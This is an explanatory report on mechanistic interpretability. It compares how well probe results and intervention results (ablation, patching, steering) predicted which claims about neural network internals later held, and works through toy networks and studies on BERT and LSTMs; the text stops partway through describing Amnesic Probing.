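# Probes versus interventions: which early evidence predicted that an interpretability claim would last

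## What is compared, and what it means for a claim to last

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. Mechanistic interpretability examines the numbers a network computes between input and output, and tries to work out how they produce its behaviour. A full account of a mechanism usually comes late, if at all, so researchers first publish an explanation sketch, which is an informal account of how a model produces a behaviour. The evidence for a sketch may be a demonstration that some information can be read out of the network, or an experiment that changes the network's internals and records what it then does. This report compares how well these two kinds of early evidence predicted what closer work found later.

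A well-known example of probe evidence comes from work on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Researchers trained small classifiers on the numbers inside each of BERT's layers and compared how well the classifiers did on different linguistic tasks. From the pattern, and without changing anything inside BERT, they argued that it processes language in the order of a traditional text-processing pipeline, with surface features first, then syntax, then meaning. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, call this "pipeline hypothesis" an early and influential argument. The classifiers' accuracies show which layers a property can be read from, but the order in which BERT computes with those properties is a further inference.

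The account of induction heads started differently. An attention head is a component that moves information from one position in a text to another. Given the sequence A B C A B, a model that has picked up the pattern should continue with C. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues described how a two-layer model does this: one head copies information about each token into the next position, and a later head, the induction head, uses that information to find what followed B last time. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that researchers removed heads from such a model and found that induction heads support its ability to learn from the prompt. They add that the mechanism is more complex in larger models, though its core principle remains.

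### The tools, on one Spanish sentence

Spanish adjectives agree with their nouns in gender, so a talented male programmer is *el programador talentoso* and a talented female one is *la programadora talentosa*. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (Amini, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) used this pair to study how language models handle grammatical gender. An obvious hypothesis is that a model, having read the noun, stores its gender and uses it to choose the adjective's ending.

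A language model is a stack of layers, each of which does a computation on the previous layer's output. At every layer, the model has a long list of numbers for each word, called activations. Researchers can treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction is a vector in that space, and they often take it to represent one concept. A simple way to get a gender direction is the mean difference, which is the average activation over feminine nouns minus the average over masculine ones.

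A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property from a model's activations without changing the model. The usual linear probe computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is a layer's activation, W and b are learned, and g turns the result into a prediction, here "masculine" or "feminine". If the probe does well on nouns it has not seen, gender is decodable from that layer.

An intervention is any deliberate change to the activations or components during a run. Three kinds matter most:

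- Ablation removes a component or a direction, or puts a neutral value in its place. To ablate a gender direction w, one replaces h with h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w, which deletes whatever part of the activation lies along w, and then checks whether the model starts to get endings wrong.
- Patching copies activations from one run into another. One runs the model on *la programadora*, stores the activation at the noun, puts it into the run on *el programador*, and looks for the feminine ending. The usual score, as Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) give it in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, is the value of some output measure after the patch minus its value before. Here that measure could be the gap between the model's scores for the two endings.
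- Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations, h + αv, to push the output towards the concept. With a larger α the feminine ending should become more likely.

Philosophers have long distinguished reading from changing. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares probing with the tradition that explains representation as carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire and a thermometer about temperature. A wall thermometer reliably shows how warm a room is, but holding a match to it does not heat the room. If the thermometer is wired to the boiler, warming it can change the heating, so the match tests whether the two are connected.

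### Four levels of claim

Interpretability claims vary in strength, and an experiment that settles a modest claim can leave a stronger one unresolved. Most published claims fall into one of four levels.

| Claim level | In the Spanish case | Evidence that supports it | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The information is present | One can read the noun's gender off a middle layer | A probe predicts gender on new nouns | Whether the model does anything with it |
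| The information is used | Changing gender inside that layer changes the ending | Ablation, patching or steering shifts the choice of ending as predicted | Whether other parts of the model do the same job |
| It sits in one place or one direction | One direction in that layer carries all the gender information that the model uses | Ablating that direction ends agreement, and ablating others does not | How the model arrives at the gender and turns it into an ending |
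| A stated algorithm computes it | One head copies gender to the adjective's position and a later layer picks the ending | Interventions on each step come out as the algorithm predicts, or the weights show the steps | Whether the same algorithm runs on other sentences and in other models |

The distinction between the first two levels has a basis in philosophy. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) summarises three conditions that the philosopher Harding proposed in 2023 for calling a pattern of activations a representation. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and the pattern must in principle be able to misrepresent the property. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) pairs each condition with an experiment. A successful probe is evidence that the pattern carries the information. Worse performance after an intervention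 removes the information is evidence that the system uses it. Better performance after an intervention corrects the pattern towards the true label is evidence that the pattern had been misrepresenting the property. On this account, a probe alone gives an upper bound on the relevant information that the model could use.

Harding ties use to a particular task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) criticises this because it makes attributions of representation less general and so less explanatory. Tying use to a task still helps in judging a record of claims, even if the criticism is right as philosophy. A model might use a noun's gender to pick an adjective but not to pick a verb, and a claim that names no behaviour is very hard to refute.

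Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make similar distinctions using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder", whose rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. Their running example is refusal, when a chat model declines a request. A probe that predicts refusal is evidence that refusal can be decoded from a layer, but not that the layer computes it. An intervention that changes how often the model refuses is evidence only that it has this effect under the conditions tested. It does not establish that the researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will persist under a new kind of jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the model's refusals.

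Interventions also leave a gap between the evidence and the claim. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists what a researcher must assume to get from a successful patch to a claim about a circuit (a set of components that together carry out a behaviour). The patched components must account for every causal route to the behaviour, the patch must not activate a dormant parallel route, and the output measure must capture the property of interest. A patch can have a large effect even when any of these assumptions is false. Claiming that a concept is a single direction has a similar weakness, because a probe returns the most predictive direction even when the concept takes up several dimensions. Grammatical gender seems to be such a concept, since Amini and colleagues found it in a small number of directions in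 all three models they studied.

The fourth level covers a different kind of question. Davies and Khakzar distinguish "semantic" interpretation, the study of what a model represents and uses, from "algorithmic" interpretation, the study of what operations it performs on those representations. A researcher could know exactly where a model represents gender without knowing how the model computes that representation.

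Authors do not always make clear which level they mean. Joshi and colleagues took 186 claims from 50 papers and gave each a rung for its method and another for its wording. In 53.5% of the 185 claims they could score, the wording was on a higher rung than the method. In 12.4% it was two rungs higher, typically because the word "encodes" was used for a probe result. These figures are rough, because a language model did the main labelling, the team checked only 43 of the claims against the original papers, and a hedge in the text did not lower a claim's rung. The team also warns readers not to take the result as a sign that the findings are untrustworthy. But it is a good reason to establish a claim's level, counting the paper's own qualifications, before asking what became of the claim. For example, a paper with "the circuit" in its abstract and an acknowledgement in its discussion that other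 circuits may exist has claimed a mechanism, but not the only one.

### Held, narrowed, overturned, undecided

A claim can meet one of four outcomes.

- It held if later work tested it at the level its authors asserted, the result agreed, and no result of similar quality stands against it.
- Later work narrowed it if part of it survived: at a lower level, for fewer models or inputs, or as one mechanism among several.
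- Later work overturned it if a test at the asserted level showed the central assertion to be false. This applies even where the original measurement repeats perfectly.
- It is undecided if nobody has run such a test, or if the tests disagree and nobody has reconciled them.

Joshi and colleagues used a similar scale for replication (replicated, partly replicated, failed, no evidence), but they report no comparison of replication between probing and intervention. Replication is also too weak a standard here. If a second team trains the same probe and gets the same accuracy, it has confirmed that the information is present, but it has not tested a sketch's claim that the model uses that information.

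The verdict on a claim also depends on when it is judged. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers, by Chughtai and colleagues in 2023 and Stander and colleagues in 2024, that explained the same behaviour by contradictory mechanisms. In 2025 a third paper, by Wu and colleagues, found both partly correct and traced the apparent conflict to differences in how the two teams had run their experiments. The right verdict on both papers therefore changed from "undecided" at the end of 2024 to "narrowed" a year later.

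Of the three kinds of later work that can move a claim from one outcome to another, new interventions are the most common. Barez and colleagues describe tests for whether a set of components is necessary (how much of the behaviour disappears when the set is ablated), sufficient (how much remains when everything else is replaced with neutral values) and specific (how little other behaviours change). They also report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in behaviour. Nearly every claim in the field would therefore fail a standard of complete explanation, so "held" has to mean that the part a claim asserts is right, even if some of the behaviour remains unexplained.

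Researchers can also reverse-engineer a network's computation from its weights, the numbers set during training. This gives the most conclusive evidence for or against claims about algorithms, but so far researchers have done it mainly in small networks.

The last is to test on new data or new models. In the Spanish example, Amini and colleagues trained probes that predicted gender from whole-sentence activations with over 90% accuracy. They then added sentences in which they had changed only the gender, some of them very odd, such as *el hombre dio a luz a 6 bebés*, "the man gave birth to 6 babies". Accuracy fell to around 60%, which they call close to chance. Much of the original accuracy apparently came from what the sentences were about. New data can therefore narrow even a claim of the lowest level, without any intervention on the model's internals.

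Lan and colleagues point out that failed reproductions and small counter-results often stay in forum posts, chat servers and private correspondence, where they are easy to lose. A count based only on papers will probably miss some claims that specialists have quietly given up.

Comparing survival rates is informative only between claims of the same level. A probe-only claim, whose first published support was decodability without an intervention, may assert only presence, which leaves few ways for it to be wrong. An intervention-backed claim, whose first support included an ablation, patching or steering result, more often asserts a location or a mechanism, and so can be wrong in more ways. If intervention-backed claims had the worse survival rate, the reason could be that they asserted more, rather than that their evidence was weaker.

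### What it means for evidence to predict

Evidence is a good predictor of a claim's truth if it turns up often when the claim is true and seldom when the claim is false. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this:

P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

Multiplying the prior odds that a claim is true by the likelihood ratio of the evidence gives the updated odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so even impressive-looking evidence is worthless if false claims produce it as often as true ones do.

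In an invented example, 400 of 1,000 sketches are true. Probes succeed on 95% of the true sketches, or 380. They also succeed on 60% of the false ones, or 360, because a network's activations contain a great deal of information that the network never uses. The likelihood ratio is about 1.6, so a successful probe raises the chance that a sketch is true from 40% to about 51%. Interventions succeed on 80% of the true sketches and 20% of the false ones, or 320 and 120. The ratio is 4, so a successful intervention raises the chance from 40% to about 73%. Probes miss fewer true sketches here, but they are much weaker evidence because they succeed so often on false ones.

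A failed probe, however, is stronger evidence against a sketch than a failed intervention. With the same numbers, a sketch has about an 8% chance of being true if its probe fails and about a 14% chance if its intervention fails. A failed probe could thus be a decent reason to drop a sketch, even if a successful probe is a poor reason to believe it.

These rates are hypothetical, and real ones have to come from the published record. Researchers mostly publish sketches whose early evidence succeeded, so the literature can show what share of probe-only and intervention-backed claims survived (the 51% and the 73% in the example), but it contains few of the failures needed to calculate the likelihood ratios. If both groups of sketches were equally likely to be true at the outset, the survival odds would still show how much better one method is than the other. In the example, the odds are 2.67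 for interventions and 1.06 for probes, a factor of about 2.5, which is also the factor between the two likelihood ratios. The assumption that both groups start out equal is doubtful, because people often run an intervention only after a probe has worked, so the sketches that reach the intervention stage may have been better to begin with. Counting directly how often each method succeeds on a false sketch requires networks whose mechanism is already known.

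## How probes and interventions can each mislead

Probes and interventions both succeed on some false sketches and fail on some true ones. A network with three activations can show how. Its input is a concept c, which is +1 for half of the inputs and −1 for the rest. In the Spanish example, +1 could stand for a feminine noun and −1 for a masculine one. The network turns c into the activations h = (h1, h2, h3) = (c, c, 0) and outputs sign(h1 + 2·h3), which is +1 for a positive sum and −1 for a negative one.

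On every ordinary input the sum is c + 2·0 = c, so the network outputs c. The equations show that c reaches the output through h1. The second activation is a copy that nothing downstream uses, and the third has a strong connection to the output but is always 0 on these inputs. Without the equations, a researcher would have to discover all this by testing.

| Test | Activations afterwards | h1 + 2·h3 | Output |
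|---|---|---|---|
| No change | (c, c, 0) | c | c |
| Set h2 to 0 | (c, 0, 0) | c | c |
| Set h1 to 0 | (0, c, 0) | 0 | a tie |
| Add −c to h3 | (c, c, −c) | c − 2c = −c | −c |

A probe that predicts +1 whenever h2 is positive is always right, but the network doesn't use h2, so ablating it changes nothing. Intervening on h3 by adding −c flips every output, but h3 is the same for every input, so it carries no information and a probe on it does no better than chance.

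More careful probing would not help with h2, because h1 and h2 have the same value in every run. Any score computed from recorded activations must therefore be the same for both. Only changing the network can show which copy it uses.

### Probes that do the work themselves

In real networks, a probe can also succeed because of what the probe itself has learned. If the activations reveal which word the model is processing, a probe trained to label parts of speech can memorise a label for each word. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to map "walk" to "verb". Accuracy achieved this way is no evidence that the model has computed the word's role in the sentence.

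To measure how much probes rely on memorising, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave them a control task with meaningless labels. They assigned a random part of speech to each word in the vocabulary, relabelled the text to match, and trained the same kind of probe on it. Since the labels are arbitrary, the probe should be able to learn them only by memorising. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. If selectivity is low, the probe's accuracy on the real task might come from memorising.

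Hewitt and Liang found that simple probes were more selective than multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs, small neural networks) and about as accurate at identifying parts of speech. MLPs were more accurate on a harder task, predicting which words depend grammatically on which others. Redesigning the MLPs made them more selective but slightly less accurate. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining such probes, often failed to make them more selective.

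Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, later agreed that probes need baselines but objected that control tasks give each word a single label. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same label every time. Unlike in any real linguistic task, the best strategy in a control task is to memorise each word's label and guess the most frequent label for unfamiliar words.

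*Probing via Prompting* (2022) prompts the language model for the label instead of using a separate classifier, which should leave little room for a probe to memorise anything. On the control task, where each word is assigned a random label, the method still scored 74.48%, within 20 points of its accuracy on real parts of speech. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective of the probes compared, which contradicted the paper's other results. The paper's explanation is that activations can contain information about labels even when the labels are random. A language model's activations usually identify the current word, and the word determines the control label.

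Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to the question they are studying. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from earlier positions, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control. The average margin was 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect classification. This shows that position alone cannot explain the probes' scores, which a comparison with chance would not have shown.

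### Properties that training did not need

A probe can have good selectivity and still find information the model doesn't use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2021), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy found that models trained to judge whether one sentence implies another encoded linguistic properties that didn't help with this task. Much of that information came from the pretrained word embeddings, the vectors a model starts with, rather than from training on the task. In synthetic tasks, probes recovered properties at well above chance even when those properties had been random noise in the training data.

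An untrained network is a stricter baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Méloux and colleagues, takes its name from a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They found brain regions that "predicted" the emotions shown, because the standard analysis tested many regions without correcting for their number.

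For neural networks, Méloux and colleagues propose randomising the weights B times, training a probe on each random network, and comparing the results with the probe on the trained network:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

Each of the three experiments used 100 random networks, so the smallest possible p was about 0.01. The first probed BERT for the sentiment of film reviews, using 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random networks at any layer. A random network still gives different words different activations, so a probe can presumably learn which words tend to appear in favourable reviews.

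The second experiment probed BERT for parts of speech, using 500 sentences. Only the middle layers beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat guessing. The third used Pythia-160m, another language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the team kept the trained word embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location (R² ≈ 0.45). The random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly, and by the last layers the trained model's advantage was statistically clear. The claim that the model builds up a representation of space is therefore defensible here, but the trained layers account for only a modest part of the probe's score.

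These experiments measure what training adds, not what the model uses. If the toy network's weights were random non-zero numbers, every activation would be a multiple of c, so a probe on any of them would be perfect. The probes on h1 and h2 would therefore both fail the random-network test, even though the network's output depends entirely on h1. A network can use information that it has passed along from its input, so failing the test undermines the claim that the network *learned* to represent something, but it is not evidence that the network ignores it.

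### Probes that miss what is there

A probe of the wrong form can also miss information that the network contains. Suppose the toy network instead picks a number a for each input, either +1 or −1 at random, and sets h1 = a and h2 = a·c. A later layer can recover c by multiplying the two, since a·a·c = c. But c = +1 gives the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while c = −1 gives (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and no straight line separates the two pairs. A linear probe can get at most three of the four points right, and ordinary training would give it weights of zero, so it would do no better than guessing. A small MLP could learn the rule easily.

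This has misled researchers, most famously when a linear probe failed on a network trained to play Othello. More expressive probes make such misses less likely, but they can also memorise more. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, tried to avoid this trade-off by replacing accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that must be very complex to reach high accuracy scores poorly on this measure. They also found that the measure, unlike selectivity, did not need careful tuning.

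A failed probe is good evidence against a claim only if the probe could have found the information in any form the claim allows. A linear probe is the right test of the claim that a model stores a concept as a direction. If the claim is only that the information is present, a failed linear probe doesn't settle whether it's true, because the model could store the information in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

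### What ablation leaves behind

Ablating h2 correctly showed that the toy network does not use it. Ablating h1 should reveal that the network relies on it, but the result depends on the replacement value. Suppose that 90% of the test inputs have c = +1. A common choice is to replace an activation with its average, which here is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The sum is then always positive, so the network always outputs +1 and its accuracy falls only from 100% to 90%, even though h1 is the only activation it uses. Accuracy would fall to 10% if h1 were replaced with −1, and to zero if h1 were replaced with its value from an input with the opposite c.

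Joshi and colleagues argue that intervening on an activation also changes how the rest of the network processes it, so the measured effect may reflect where the new value came from or how strongly the researcher applied it. Some later disputes over how well circuits score stem from these choices.

Later layers may also make up for what an ablation removes. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which might encourage such backups by randomly switching off parts of a network during training.

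Self-repair can hide a mechanism, as a small addition to the toy network shows. Suppose the network adds to its sum a later unit that equals h2 when h1 is 0 and is 0 otherwise. Ordinary runs are unaffected. When h1 is ablated, the added unit supplies c and the output stays the same. Ablating h2 alone also has no effect, and only ablating both destroys the behaviour. A researcher who ablated one component at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Patching works better in this case because copying h1 from an input with the opposite c sets h1 to −c, which keeps the added unit at 0 and flips the output.

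Interventions can also produce false negatives because of self-repair, in which other components compensate for the ablated one. An ablation that has no effect is strong evidence against a proposed mechanism only if the researcher has reason to think this compensation didn't happen.

### Steering from an empty place

In the toy experiment, the researcher has to know c to add −c to h3, but controlling the output doesn't require this outside information, because adding a constant also works. Adding 1 to h3 makes the sum c + 2, which is 3 or 1, so the output is always +1. Subtracting 1 makes the output always −1. The direction (0, 0, 1) therefore controls the network's output on every input, although the activation along it is 0 whatever the concept is.

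Joshi and colleagues describe steering results as evidence for a control handle, which is weaker than evidence that the model represents the concept there. They suggest that a stronger claim needs signs that the direction is a stable internal variable, such as transfer to new distributions and little effect on other behaviour. These tests would not expose the error here, because steering h3 works on every possible input and there is no other behaviour to disturb. They are still sensible for real models, where a steering direction often mixes several concepts.

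### A patch that succeeds through the wrong route

Patching individual activations seems safer than steering, because it copies values that the network produced. Patching h3 from any run into any other replaces 0 with 0, so it correctly has no effect. But researchers often patch along a direction that spans several activations, and this can set them to values that the network never produces.

Take the direction v = (0, 1, 1)/√2, which gives equal weight to h2 and h3. The original run has activations h = (c, c, 0), and the run to copy from has the opposite concept, so its activations are h′ = (−c, −c, 0). To patch along v, one replaces the component of h along v with that of h′ and leaves the rest alone:

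1. The original component is h·v = c/√2.
2. The component to copy is h′·v = −c/√2.
3. The difference is −2c/√2 = −√2c. Multiplied by v, it gives the change (0, −c, −c).
4. The new activations are (c, c, 0) + (0, −c, −c) = (c, 0, −c).
5. The sum is c + 2·(−c) = −c, so the output flips.

Patching h2 alone gives (c, −c, 0) and doesn't change the output, and patching h3 alone changes nothing. The patch along v works because h2 differs between the two runs and h3 is connected to the output, but nothing links h2 and h3 in ordinary runs.

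A probe and an ablation would not have given a warning, because both would have supported v, as the patch did. The component along v is c/√2, so a probe on it is perfect. Ablating v leaves (c, c/2, −c/2), for which the sum is c − c = 0, so the network can no longer answer.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) and called it an interpretability illusion. They demonstrated it with a similar mathematical example and then in language models, on factual recall and on a task where the model must name the right person in a sentence about two people. They did not reject patching along directions altogether, and gave a successful example in which earlier analysis of the circuit had shown where to look.

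In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that good explanations can also count as illusions under this definition, and that the illusions observed in practice were artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. They also credited the original paper with advancing the field.

The toy network supports the first part of the reply. The direction the network really uses, (1, 0, 0), is the sum of two perpendicular vectors, p = (2/3, 1/3, −1/3) and q = (1/3, −1/3, 1/3). The component along p tracks c perfectly, but changing it has no effect on the output, because 2/3 + 2·(−1/3) = 0. Changing the component along q does affect the output, but in ordinary runs that component is always c/3 − c/3 = 0. So h1, like v, splits into an inert part that carries the information and a dormant part that can change the output.

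The direction v looks wrong because we assume that h1, h2 and h3 are the natural parts of the network. That assumption is reasonable if they are separate components, such as neurons that do different jobs, but much less reasonable if they are arbitrary coordinates. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that finding such a split is not enough to identify an illusion. But their argument does not show that we can infer the network's normal route from a successful patch, as Makelov and colleagues argued we cannot. A published claim that rests on patching along a learned direction needs some independent reason to prefer that direction.

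### Complete or selective

Interventions on real models have the further difficulty that a researcher can rarely change one property and nothing else. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured two kinds of failure. An intervention is complete if it fully changes or removes the property it targets, and selective if it leaves other properties alone. (This is a different use of "selective" from Hewitt and Liang's, which concerns a probe's score on random labels.)

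The team tested BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", with the verb hidden. BERT must predict "locks" rather than "lock" because "boy" is singular, regardless of the number of "keys". The team intervened on the subject's number, then used separately trained validation probes to read the number of each noun from the altered activations. Completeness is 1 minus the distance between the validation probe's prediction and the prediction it should give after a perfect intervention. Selectivity is 1 minus the scaled change in the prediction for the other noun. Reliability is their harmonic mean, 2CS/(C + S), which is low if either is low.

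They compared three types of method. INLP and RLACE try to remove the property by deleting the directions that linear classifiers rely on. AlterRep pushes the activations to the other side of linear classifiers, from singular to plural or the reverse. The remaining methods, FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, adjust the activations until an MLP probe predicts the opposite value. In BERT's final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting, the results were:

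| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Reverses the property, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Reverses the property, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Reverses the property, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Reverses the property, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Removes the property, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
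| RLACE | Removes the property, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

No method did well in every layer. The nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. More reliable interventions tended to have larger effects on behaviour. Before any intervention, BERT chose the right verb 98.62% of the time, but at most settings AlterRep made it choose the wrong one almost every time.

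INLP and AlterRep used the same classifiers in this experiment, and Canby and colleagues suggest that their results differ because of the activations each method tries to produce. AlterRep can make activations encode "plural", as they would for an ordinary sentence with a plural subject. INLP tries to remove number altogether, which produces activations that match no input, since no English sentence has a subject without number. The validation probes were not trained on such activations, so some of the low completeness may be due to the probes that measured it.

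Given these numbers, a published null result from a removal method probably deserves little weight, since much of the property may have survived. A large effect from one of the nonlinear methods is also ambiguous, because the method may have damaged something else. The experiment covers only one model and two properties with two values each, so the exact figures may not apply to other settings.

Using probes to judge interventions is also somewhat circular. Replacing h1 with −c in the toy network changes exactly what the network uses and flips the output. But a validation probe that had learned to read h2 would detect no change, so the intervention would get a completeness of zero. Completeness covers all decodable information about a property, including copies that don't affect behaviour.

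### Several explanations, one causal test

One explanation of the toy network is that it keeps c in h1, and a rival explanation is that it keeps c along v. A standard way to compare them is an interchange intervention, which patches the proposed location from a second input and checks whether the output matches the explanation's prediction. The share of correct predictions is the interchange-intervention accuracy. Both explanations score 100%, because patching h1 and patching along v both turn the sum into −c when the two inputs differ and leave it unchanged when they agree. Infinitely many other directions would also score 100%.

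In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the available observations determine it uniquely. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues argue that many explanations in interpretability are not identifiable. For probes, they attribute this mainly to underspecification, since many classifiers fit the same data. Restricting the allowed explanations helps. Interventions suffer mainly from overdetermination, because a network may contain several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the behaviour, and running more varied interventions helps with this.

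The worked example has an input X that is 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B that both copy it, and an output that is 1 if either node is 1. The test for whether a circuit is faithful sets everything outside it to 0 and checks that the output still equals X. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all pass perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves {A} and {B} tied, and since swapping the two nodes leaves the network unchanged, no neutral preference can choose between them. Setting individual nodes by hand resolves the ambiguity. Forcing A to 1 makes the output 1 even when X is 0, whereas circuit {B} predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way, leaving only {A, B}.

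The same approach works on the toy network. If c reached the output only along v, changing h1 alone would do nothing, but it flips the output. If h1 were the only activation that could affect the output, changing h3 would do nothing, but that also flips it. These results rule out both claims and leave the full formula, h1 + 2·h3, together with the observation that h3 is 0 in ordinary runs. The interventions to try are obvious in a network this small, but in a large one, redundant routes may operate only in some contexts, and Méloux and colleagues regard finding the right set of interventions as an open problem.

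In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues listed every candidate explanation for small networks that compute logical functions. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, that one circuit could have several interpretations, and that several algorithms could match the same network.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables may be arbitrarily complicated. They then reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, which could not perform the task. Most researchers use linear mappings, which are far more restrictive, so the result does not invalidate their findings. But a high score supports an algorithm only if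 there is a reason to believe that the network represents the relevant variables in the form the mapping assumes.

### The three rungs, tried on the toy network

Joshi and colleagues draw on Pearl's ladder of association, intervention and counterfactual for a general rule that evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. Interventional claims concern average effects, whereas a counterfactual claim concerns a single case, such as what a network that produced a particular output on a particular input would have produced if some activation had been different.

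The rule handles the simplest mistake well. A perfect probe on h2 supports a claim of association, while the claim that the network uses h2 belongs on the second rung, where ablation refutes it. The rule also helps with h3, but it needs care. Steering shows that changing h3 changes the output, but not that h3 represents c. A simple probe on the lower rung would have exposed that mistake, so probes are still useful when interventions are available.

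The patch along v is a harder case, because everything it directly establishes on the second rung is true, and moving to the third does not reveal the problem. Pearl's method for counterfactuals has three steps. For a run with c = +1, the first step infers that the input was +1, the activations were (1, 1, 0), and nothing else affected the result. The second reverses the component along v, which gives (1, 0, −1). The third computes the output, which is −1. So it is also true that the output would have been −1 had the component along v been reversed in this run. A true statement on any of the three rungs is compatible with the false claim that the network normally works through v. Joshi and colleagues allow for this by treating uniqueness as a separate problem of identifiability, which can arise even when the evidence is on the right rung.

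However, they are more pessimistic about counterfactuals than the toy network warrants. They argue that ordinary patching carries out only the middle step, and that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too strong for claims about activations. A researcher can produce the counterfactual by rerunning a network on the same input, with any randomness held fixed, and changing one activation.

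Their worry applies more strongly to claims about concepts. If c had been −1, the activations would have been (−1, −1, 0). Patching along v instead produces (1, 0, −1), and patching h1, the activation that the network uses, produces (−1, 1, 0). No input could have caused either result. Only replacing h1 and h2 together reproduces the true counterfactual for c, and that patch cannot show which of them the network uses.

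## Experiments that measured both on the same model

The equations of the three-activation network were known, so it was clear which tests had given wrong results. Trained models can't be checked this way, but a researcher can still run a probe and an intervention on the same model, with the same concept and data, and see whether the results agree.

### Early tests on grammar

In one of the earlier studies, the intervention supported the probe's finding. *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) studied subject-verb agreement, as in "the boy with the keys locks the door", in an LSTM, an older design that reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward.

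The team trained probes to predict from the activations whether the verb should be singular or plural. In the second layer's memory, the probes were right 91% of the time when the model went on to prefer the correct verb, but only 65% of the time when it preferred the wrong one. The two groups of sentences already differed at the subject, before any distracting noun appeared. This suggested that many agreement errors begin with a badly stored subject.

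To test it, the team paused the model just after the subject and used the probe to edit the activations. The edit replaced the activations h with h − η ∂E/∂h, where E is the probe's error and η = 0.5. This small step moves the probe's prediction towards the correct number (singular or plural). The model then processed the rest of the sentence as usual. The edit raised the model's accuracy in choosing the right verb from 78.1% to 85.4% in natural sentences, and from 70.7% to 75.6% in nonsense sentences with the same grammar.

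The test set was small, with 41 natural sentences and 369 nonsense ones, so the gains amount to about three and 18 sentences, respectively. The edit also required knowing the correct answer, and the team did not compare it with an equally large change in an unrelated direction. Still, a small change at the place and moment picked out by the probe altered the choice of verb several words later, consistent with the sketch, which is decent evidence that the model uses the information. The gradient-based methods that Canby and colleagues later tested on BERT work on the same principle.

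Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tried the reverse, deleting what a probe could find and measuring what the model lost. They tested six grammatical and semantic properties in BERT. For part of speech, the procedure goes like this:

1. Run BERT on text with labelled words and store the activations. The team used 100,000 words.
2. Train a linear classifier, with weights W₁, to predict each word's part of speech.
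3. Project the activations onto the null space of W₁, which is the set of all h for which W₁h = 0. If P₁ is this projection, then W₁P₁h = 0 for every h, so the classifier can no longer distinguish any two words.
4. Train a new classifier on the projected activations, because part of speech may also be decodable from other directions, and remove those directions in the same way.
5. Repeat until a new classifier does at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.
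6. Pass what is left of the activations to the rest of BERT and measure how often it still predicts the right word.

When W₁ has a single row, step 3 is the ablation formula from the Spanish example. The repeated version is INLP, one of the removal methods that Canby and colleagues compared. As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions.

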